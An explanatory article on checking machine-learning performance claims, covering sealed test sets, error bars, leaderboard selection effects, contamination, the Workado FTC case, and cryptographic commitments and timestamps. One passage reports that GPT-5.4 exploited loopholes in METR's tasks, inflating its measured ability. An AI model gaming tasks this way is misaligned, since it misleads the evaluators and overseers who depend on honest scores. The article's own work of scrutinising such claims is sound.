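# Sealed test sets, timestamped prediction logs and outside audits as proof of machine-learning performance

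## What does a performance claim say, and what would it take to check it?

A performance claim is a statement that a machine-learning model reaches a particular score on particular data under a particular metric. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and nobody can tell from the program's code how often it will be right. To find out, somebody has to run it on cases and count how many it gets right. Banks make performance claims about models that predict which borrowers will default, device makers about software that reads X-rays, funds about models that forecast prices, and AI companies about chatbots that answer exam questions.

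Most people who rely on a performance figure cannot recalculate it, because the model is a trade secret, the data are private, or the forecasts sit in the forecaster's own files. Other evidence can stand in for the claimant's word: test data that developers cannot see until they have frozen the model, forecasts that a third party dates before the event, pass marks that the tester files before the result, and audits by outsiders. Forecasting platforms, banks and medical regulators already use some of these. Their use for language models is still new. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

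### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a lender tells investors that its model for predicting loan defaults is "91% accurate on 2,000 held-out loans". Held-out loans are loans the lender did not use to build the model. The claim means that the model labelled 1,820 of them correctly and 180 wrongly. This is clear, but it doesn't give an outsider enough information to repeat the measurement.

"Our default model" refers to a series of versions, because lenders refit their models as repayments come in. The 91% belongs to one version, with one cut-off above which a predicted risk counts as "default". A language model's name specifies even less of what was tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the reasoning setting, the tools, the surrounding software and the budget along with the model. It cites a British government test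 of hacking skills in which a token budget ten times larger improved performance by up to 59% (tokens are the word fragments a model processes).

The loans also need to be described by year, region and kind of borrower. The sample cannot include rejected applicants, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The date of measurement matters because a loan that looks sound after six months may default in its second year.

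Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, and it can be nearly worthless for a rare event. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026) compares language models on a test of the same size, 2,000 held-out credit-card clients, of whom 22.1% defaulted. A rule that labels everybody "no default" scores 77.9% there, so 91% would be an achievement. But if only 9% of the lender's 2,000 test borrowers defaulted, the same rule would score 91% while missing all 180 defaulters. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), four standard models reached 87–92% accuracy on two sets of credit data, but on one of the sets three of the four did not flag a single applicant. An investor therefore needs the default rate and the model's recall, the share of actual defaulters it caught, to interpret the 91%.

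Finally, a reader needs to know who measured the performance and how many times. Here the lender measured it, and the sentence omits the number of attempts, which is quite normal. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for AI models on benchmarks, which are shared test sets with a fixed scoring rule. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Of the roughly 50,000 distinct results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that someone else would need to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same pair, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders about a sixth of them. The study also compared 181 groups of scores that several organisations had published under the same metric, and in just over half of them the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold.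 Some of that disagreement is probably chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, but a reader who sees only one of the scores can't tell that the others differ.

### Training, tuning and test data

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) writes that machine learning depends on "one simple trick": split the data, let developers do what they like with one part, and rank the models on the other. In practice there are usually three parts. The software fits the model's internal numbers to the training data. Developers use the tuning data to choose among versions and settings, such as the cut-off for "default". Textbooks often call these validation data, but banks use "validation" to mean a review by people other than the developers. Test data are for measuring the finished model's performance.

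A score on training data is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new cases. The credit-card study trained its conventional models on 24,000 clients, and a program that merely stored those clients with their outcomes would score 100% on them without being able to predict the outcome for a new applicant. Scores on tuning data become misleading more gradually. Developers don't fit the model to these data directly, but they keep settings that raise the score, and any of those settings may have raised it only because of chance features of those particular loans. The same thing happens to test data once developers change the model in response to its test score. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the model then depends on the test data, so the ordinary reasoning behind the test no longer applies. The score can keep rising while performance on new cases stays the same.

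People who evaluate a ready-made language model without training it can still fit the wording of their instructions and the settings to the test questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that links nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to explore with two to five items, tune on roughly 70–80% of the rest, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score alone. It lists tuning on the items used for the reported score among "the most common and consequential mistakes".

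The practical harm from reusing a test set is less clear than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, in which entrants repeatedly saw their scores on one held-out set, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the rankings on the two sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting, in which models are fitted to the quirks of the first set. A reused test set is therefore not necessarily worthless. But this comparison required a set that entrants could not react to, and a lender without one cannot show that its own reuse was harmless.

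### The margin of error

Another 2,000 loans would give a slightly different score, even in a perfectly honest test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger population of similar items. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of that share, meaning the typical size of the chance error in it, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

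For the lender, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09/2,000), or about 0.64 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here about 1.3 points, so the claim amounts to a figure between 89.7% and 92.3%. Halving that margin would take four times as many loans.

Suppose a rival reports 90% on 2,000 loans of its own. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 0.93 points. The lender's one-point lead therefore has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the lender cannot claim to be ahead. If both models had been tested on the same loans, an analyst could compare them loan by loan, which usually narrows the margin because models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. That comparison requires a record of every individual result, which is one practical reason to keep those records along with the headline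 figure.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and they often are not. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text, Miller found a true standard error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. Loans can cluster in the same way, for instance when a factory closes and forty of its workers stop repaying their loans. With clustering as strong as in the reading test, the lender's margin would be nearly 4 points. Most published scores include no margin at all, a problem *evalci* (2026) still reported two years after Miller.

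NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If the lender's model always returns the same answer for the same loan, its accuracy on those 2,000 loans is exactly 91%. The 1.3-point margin applies only to accuracy on other loans of the same sort, and next year's borrowers may be different. The formula also assumes a clean test. A model whose makers had seen the answers might score 99%, and the formula would still give a margin of only 0.4 points.

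### Five doubts

An outsider who has the version, the data, the metric and the margin still has reasons to doubt the claim, and addressing each reason requires a different record.

1. Had the model or its makers seen the answers? A sealed test set, which the developers cannot see or query until they freeze the model, addresses this for fixed tests, and a trusted timestamp from before the event does so for forecasts.
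2. Was this the best of many tries? A complete log of attempts or forecasts, kept where nobody can quietly delete the failures, shows how many there were.
3. Did somebody choose the pass mark afterwards? Preregistration fixes the method, the metric and the pass mark before the results exist.
4. Is the tested model the one in use? A fingerprint of the model file ties the test to one version, and an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running, can tie that version to the live service.
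5. Did the tester do the calculation correctly? An auditor can redo it from the individual results, and where those must stay secret a zero-knowledge proof can show that the arithmetic is right without revealing them.

The fourth doubt, whether the model in use is the one that was tested, deserves more attention than it gets. Investors read about the tested model, but the lender may be using a different one to assess applicants. Customers who use a language model over the internet face the same problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could bill for one model and covertly serve a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats substitution on a small share of requests as the hard case, since it saves the provider money and leaves most answers unchanged. Honest providers also vary their settings, usually without documenting them, so if an auditor can see only the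 answers, a service that behaves differently from the auditor's own copy may still be running the right model.

In the fifth doubt, "calculation" includes deciding what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured in human working time. Its first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks, which checking the arithmetic would not have revealed. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

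### Hashes and signatures

Several of these records rest on two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Its length is fixed whatever the size of the file (the common SHA-256 method always gives 64 characters), and it depends on the entire contents, so changing one loan from "repaid" to "defaulted" produces a different hash. NIST's glossary entry *hash function* lists the two properties that matter. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a file that produces it. If the lender publishes the hash of its test file today and hands the file to an auditor next year, the auditor recomputes the hash and sees whether the two match. (Where an outsider could guess the contents and test the guess, the lender adds a random value before hashing, which makes the hash a commitment.)

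A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer holds two matching long numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anybody may have. Software typically hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, which anyone with the file and the public key can check. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, so the lender cannot easily disown it later. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) warns that all of this depends on keeping the private key secret. A signature does not establish a date, because a signer can write any date into the file before signing it.

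### An unaltered record and a true claim

Both tools protect a record against change from a certain point on, but they don't show whether the record was right at that point. A lender can hash and sign a spreadsheet in which half the outcomes are wrong, and every check will succeed. The tools also don't show whether the claim follows from the record, which was the problem in one real case.

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that labels text as human or AI-written, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged the figure in its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025. Students in Norway had built the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on data they had not used for training and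 published the results. The 98.3% came from academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

By this account, nobody had tampered with the results. If Workado had hashed, signed and timestamped the students' results, an outsider could have confirmed that they were genuine and still been misled, because the advertisement was about a different kind of text from the one tested. Claims can also confuse one metric with another. An FTC press release gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text, whereas the complaint describes it as the share of AI-written text detected.

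Under the settlement, Workado may not make claims about how well such a tool works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), and the company must post a description of it on its website within a day of making the claim. Customers can then at least see that the test used research abstracts and decide whether those resemble a sales page.

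## How do reported scores come to overstate performance?

Workado's 98.3% was a real measurement, but on the wrong kind of text. A score can also overstate performance on the kind of data it describes, even when nobody lies. A developer may test many versions and report the one that scored highest partly by luck, or the training data may accidentally include the test answers.

### The best of many tries

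Suppose a developer trains k versions of a model that are all equally good, runs each on the same benchmark and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true accuracy p plus a chance error. On a test of several hundred items, that error behaves much like SE × Z, where SE is the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) and Z is a random draw from the normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score therefore overstates the true accuracy, on average, by

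inflation = SE × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)]

The second factor is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals the integral of z · kφ(z)Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ over all z, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

Suppose 27 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, are scored on a test of 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points, so the highest score will be about 82.5% on average, 2.5 points too high. The usual 95% interval around 82.5% runs from 80.2% to 84.9%, which excludes the true accuracy. Testing 100 versions would increase the inflation only to 3.2 points. Using four times as many test items would halve the inflation.

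This assumes that the versions make independent errors, which is unrealistic because they all answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every version benefits, and this doesn't affect which one wins. Only the part of the error that is unique to each version inflates the winner's score. When the errors of every pair of versions have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it, and it disappears if all the versions get exactly the same items right.

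| Versions tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 27 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

A developer can also get several scores to pick from by rerunning one unchanged model, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this variation, called prediction noise, from the noise due to the choice of questions.

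On real leaderboards the models are not equally good, and nobody knows the correlations in advance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks thousands of times and re-ranking the models each time. Each sampled task included every model's result, which preserved the correlations. They then measured how much higher each sample's top model scored on that sample than on the full benchmark, and scaled the gap to the benchmark's full size. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

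One of these was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two of its 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The formula above, which assumes equally good entries with independent errors, would give nearly 5 points, so it can greatly exaggerate the inflation. Still, 0.9 points is large for this benchmark, where 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Those new leaders may have been better, but their small leads were weak evidence of it.

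Xu and colleagues could make this correction because they had the results of every entry on the leaderboard. If a developer tries 27 versions in private and publishes one score, an outsider can't make the correction without knowing k, the number of versions tried.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 and identified unannounced models. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta had another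 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they ran a small trial with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different release candidates for a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

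In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operator, LMArena, points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, but reporting only the higher score inflates results even when the gap is noise. A margin of about 20 points either way implies a standard error of roughly 10, and a provider who always reported the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average.

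The operators have a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That is close to what the formula above predicts, and a model with an 11-point lead wins only about 51.6% of the time. Votes cast after the release also dilute the lucky ones. LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the rating would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

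*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the same simulation, adds that picking a variant that really is better introduces no bias, and that helping providers do so is part of a benchmark's job. But the chosen variant is the one that wins Arena votes, which is not necessarily the one that is better in general. Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data and saw the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this result doesn't carry over to human votes because a language model judges ArenaHard.

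The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and any provider could use it, while Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so. Either way, a reader who sees one rating can't tell how many others there were. The programmer Simon Willison made this complaint about the first response, in which LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for released models.

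### Leakage before language models

Selection typically adds a few points to a reported score, but leakage can add far more. Leakage is any route by which information about the answers reaches the model or its developers before the test. Scientists were making this mistake well before chatbots. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered 20 reviews that had found such errors in 329 papers across 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. They sorted the leaks into eight types, including test cases that duplicate training cases and predictors that would not be available at the time of the forecast.

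They then tried to reproduce research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed to far outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper that claimed this failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Reading the papers would not have exposed any of these errors, so a reviewer needed the data and the code.

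The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), counted 294 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024, the running list on the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals come from reviews that looked for problems, so they don't measure what share of all machine-learning-based research has leaks.

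### Test answers in the training data

For language models the main worry is contamination, in which test items or close variants get into the training data, usually because both come from the web. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by deliberately contaminating models. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, into the training text. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, which ranged from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

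With ten or fewer copies of the test problems in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than clean models did. With around 100 copies, they scored at or near the maximum. The same number of copies also raised larger models' scores more. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, every model's score fell to the level of the clean models, at or near zero. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

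Contamination showed up much earlier in a finer measure, how well a model predicts the reference solutions word by word. A single copy of the test set in the training data was enough for almost all the models to do better on this measure than the researchers estimated an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power, although that estimate extrapolates a fitted curve very far.

Training on additional fresh text reduced the effect of contamination, and the larger models lost their advantage more readily. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. A tester who suspects memorisation can therefore reword the questions or raise the temperature and see whether the score falls sharply.

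The threshold of 100 copies shouldn't be applied to commercial models. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the researchers trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies would make up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. One benchmark would never make up that much of an ordinary collection of web pages. The models were also too small to solve such problems without having seen them in training, so the experiment can't show how much contamination would raise the score of a model that could already solve many of them.

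### OpenAI's audit of a coding test

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides evidence about commercial models. Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from a bug already fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. But because the projects are public, the original fixes are on the web for anyone to train on.

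OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so a judge model checked the strongest cases of apparent memorization for leaks.

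The audit also covered the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked. Even an excellent programmer would probably fail these flawed tasks, which number about 82 and make up 16% of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software version that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required.

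One error therefore lowered the published scores and another raised them, and OpenAI did not estimate the net effect. If memory explained all 31 of those successes, it would have added 6.2 points, but it may have helped on other tasks too.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

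### When somebody else runs the test

If reported scores are often too high, independent testers should get lower ones. Readers can rarely check this. The audit by Reuel and colleagues covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and nearly all the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. That party was often an outside leaderboard rather than the developer. Developer-only reporting was most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), in which models carry out tasks with tools, and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

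The same audit's figures on disagreement depend heavily on what it counted. Scores differed by more than its threshold in just over half of the groups that several organisations reported, but in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party. Neither figure shows whose scores were higher, so they are better evidence that set-ups vary than that developers exaggerate.

Part of a model's reported lead over its rivals may come from different instructions or settings if the developers didn't rerun the rival models under a single set-up. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, had two language models code a random sample of 40 technical reports on openly available models, and a program checked every quotation the language models relied on. The developers had rerun the rival models this way in only 8 of the 40 reports.

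The best evidence in the developers' favour comes from Epoch AI, a research group that ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on the best available model from each of eight developers. Its results matched the published scores within the margin of error in all eight cases. The most that a published score exceeded Epoch AI's was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers (the eighth, for a Mistral model, came from an outside tester). Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the seven together averaged 1.1 points higher, which could easily be chance. The comparison would reveal gross fabrication, but Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a single developer's score had to be about 4 to 6 points off to stand out. The 2.5-point gain from picking the best of 27 versions would have gone unnoticed,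 and so would contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions scores just as well when an outsider runs the test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for that kind of inflation more directly. It estimated models' abilities once from nine benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores and once from ten on which they don't. If developers were training for the benchmarks they report, or reporting only favorable results, their models should look stronger on the first set. The paper found no statistically significant sign of this. The result is consistent with modest inflation but makes large inflation unlikely.

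### Deceit and honest error

The clearest case of misleading conduct involves Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The Arena's operators had already complained in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on their leaderboard was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's listed name did include the word "Experimental". Each score may have been correct for the model tested, but a reader would have assumed that all the scores came from the same model.

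Other practices are harder to classify. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers who choose training examples that closely resemble the test items, which has much the same effect as memorisation. A developer could do this to raise the score, or because the benchmark covers skills that customers want.

Mistakes can raise or lower a score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a bug in a widely used program for grading MATH answers made models look worse than they were. The program gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to correct it. Model developers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a pleasing one, so mistakes that lower scores probably get fixed sooner. Published scores would then tend to be too high even if every developer were honest.

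## What does a trusted timestamp prove?

A forecast that came true is impressive only if its author wrote it before the event. A trusted timestamp is evidence from someone other than the author that a file existed by a stated time. It can also date a test set, a model file or a list of pass marks.

The date a computer shows beside a file doesn't prove that the file existed on that date. It comes from the computer's own clock, which the owner can set to any time, and a one-line command can change a file's date without touching the clock. Dates in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, are also unreliable because Git takes the date of each commit (a saved version) from the author's machine, and the author can type in a different one. Each commit includes the hash of the commit before it, so changing an old version changes every later hash. But an author can rebuild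 the whole history with any dates and a new set of consistent hashes, and only someone who had kept one of the old hashes would notice.

### Committing to a secret forecast

Forecasters often want to keep a forecast private until the event, for instance because others could trade on it. They can publish its hash now and the forecast later, but the hash alone may reveal the forecast. If a fund's forecast of whether a central bank will cut interest rates is a file containing only the word "yes", anybody can hash "yes" and "no" and see which result matches the published hash. A whole-number percentage is hardly safer, since there are only 101 possibilities to try.

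The fund can prevent this by publishing a commitment instead:

1. The fund's computer draws a random value r of 256 bits and computes c = H(r, "yes"), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256.
2. The fund publishes c and keeps r and the forecast secret.
3. After the bank's decision, the fund publishes r and "yes", and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

An outsider would now have to try "yes" and "no" with about 10⁷⁷ possible random values, which no computer could do. The random value has to be long, because a four-digit number would leave only 20,000 combinations to try. The fund can't switch its answer to "no", because it can't feasibly find another random value r′ for which H(r′, "no") also equals c.

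The format of the file also matters. If the fund wrote a forecast of "7" percent followed by a random value beginning with 5, it could later claim that the forecast was 75 percent and that the random value started one character later. Fixing the length of the random value rules this out.

George, a pseudonymous developer who works in AI, describes in *Sealed Predictions* a free website that automates these steps. The site publishes each prediction's hash and a short teaser, then publishes the prediction and the random value on a date the user has chosen. Users can't delete predictions, even ones that fail. But George can decrypt predictions early, and because the hashes are on George's own site, a sceptic also has to trust George about when they appeared. Other ways of dating a hash reduce this reliance on one person.

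### Timestamp authorities

A forecaster can pay or ask a company to sign the hash together with the time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard procedure, usually known as RFC 3161. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their specifications.)

The fund sends the hash and the name of the hash function to the company, which is called a timestamp authority. Preferably, the fund also sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The authority never sees the file. It returns a digitally signed token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number and any nonce the fund sent.

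The fund then checks that the token has the right hash and nonce, that the signature is valid and that the authority's certificate is still in force. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to its owner. The right nonce shows that the reply is not a copy of an old one. Years later, an outsider with the file, the token and the certificates can hash the file again and check the signature without contacting the fund or the authority.

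A token can also include a margin of error for the authority's clock. If two tokens each have a margin of one second, their times must generally differ by more than two seconds for anyone to be sure which came first. This rarely matters for election forecasts, but it could matter for share price forecasts.

A trusted timestamp's value as proof depends on the authority's private key. When an authority retires a key in the normal way, it revokes the certificate and states the reason, and timestamps it signed before the revocation remain valid. If it omits the reason, verifiers must treat every timestamp signed with that key as invalid.

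Theft of the key is worse because the thief can sign tokens with any date, including dates before the theft. Nobody can then trust any token from that key, even a genuine one. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help separate genuine tokens from forgeries. They also suggest that users get tokens from two authorities, so that a thief would have to steal both keys.

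Even a well-guarded key has a limited life, because computers get faster and researchers find weaknesses. The 2001 standard uses MD5 and SHA-1 as example hash functions, and researchers have since broken both by producing different files with the same hash. Owners can protect an old token by getting a new timestamp before the old method fails. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, point out that the new timestamp has to cover the file and the old token together. Haber and Stornetta had earlier mistakenly proposed renewing the token alone. If somebody can make two files with the same old hash, the old token fits both, and renewing it doesn't show which file existed at the time.

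Under Article 41 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation (No 910/2014), courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data attached to it are intact. Anyone who disputes the date therefore has to produce evidence against it. The presumption doesn't cover who wrote the file or whether its contents are true. To qualify, a timestamp must come from a provider that a national supervisor has approved, use a clock tied to Coordinated Universal Time, and bind the time to the data so that later changes can be detected. Courts can't reject other timestamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but the presumption doesn't apply to them.

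### Linked timestamps

A signature doesn't stop a dishonest authority from signing a false date. If the fund bribed the authority to put last Tuesday's date on a new forecast, the token would pass every check. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a way to make this much harder. Their timestamping service numbers its certificates and includes in each one information from the one before. The nth certificate is

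Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here t is the time, ID identifies the customer, y is the hash of the customer's file, and L is the link to the previous certificate. The service signs Cₙ and, once the next request arrives, tells the customer the identity of the next requester.

To backdate the fund's forecast to last Tuesday, the service would have to put the forecast's hash into the next certificate it issued that day, but another customer already has that certificate. The service can't date a certificate ahead either, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that other customers will submit just before the false date. A sceptic can ask the next customer for their certificate, look for the fund's hash in it, and continue along the chain as far as they like. The service could then cheat only by inventing a chain of fake customers long enough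 that the sceptic gives up checking.

Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme with no central service, in which the file's hash determines which k users have to sign it. If a fraction ε of users are dishonest, a forger would have to try about ε⁻ᵏ files to find one whose signers are all dishonest. If a tenth of users are dishonest and 20 have to sign, that is about 10²⁰ files.

Publishing a hash from the chain, for example in a newspaper, exposes fake chains more simply, because a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has run a linked chain since 1995, and that its current hash was appearing in the *New York Times* in 2018.

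### Merkle trees

Following a long chain one certificate at a time is slow, so Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, now usually called a Merkle tree. A program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so publishing the root shows that every entry under it existed by then.

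Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also known as RFC 9162, give an example with seven entries. If h₁ to h₇ are the hashes of the entries, and h₁₂ is the hash of h₁ and h₂ together, then

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇), where h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇ = H(h₅₆, h₇)

If the fund's forecast is entry 4, the proof that it belongs to the tree, called an inclusion proof, consists of h₃, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. An outsider checks it in four steps:

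1. Hash the forecast to get h₄.
2. Combine h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Combine h₁₂ and h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. Combine h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇, and compare the result with the published root.

If the recomputed root matches the published one, the forecast was in the tree when the root was published, because faking the other hashes would require finding two inputs with the same hash. An outsider can check this without seeing the other six entries.

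Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) therefore needs only 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the whole proof is 640 bytes.

### Many files in one Bitcoin block

OpenTimestamps, a free service started by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, uses Merkle trees to date any number of hashes with a single Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin is a public ledger of payments, stored as a chain of blocks on thousands of computers. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, and making a block takes an enormous amount of computation. To change an old block, a forger would have to redo that computation for it and every later block, and overtake the rest of the network as it adds new ones. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust a timestamp company or its key.

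The forecaster sends a hash to several "calendar" servers, which reply within about a second. This reply is only a pending timestamp until the servers put a root into a Bitcoin transaction. The forecaster's software then collects the hashes that connect the file to the block. Adding more files takes almost no extra resources. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Todd timestamped all 750 million of the archive's files. A single tree of that size would need at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, per proof.

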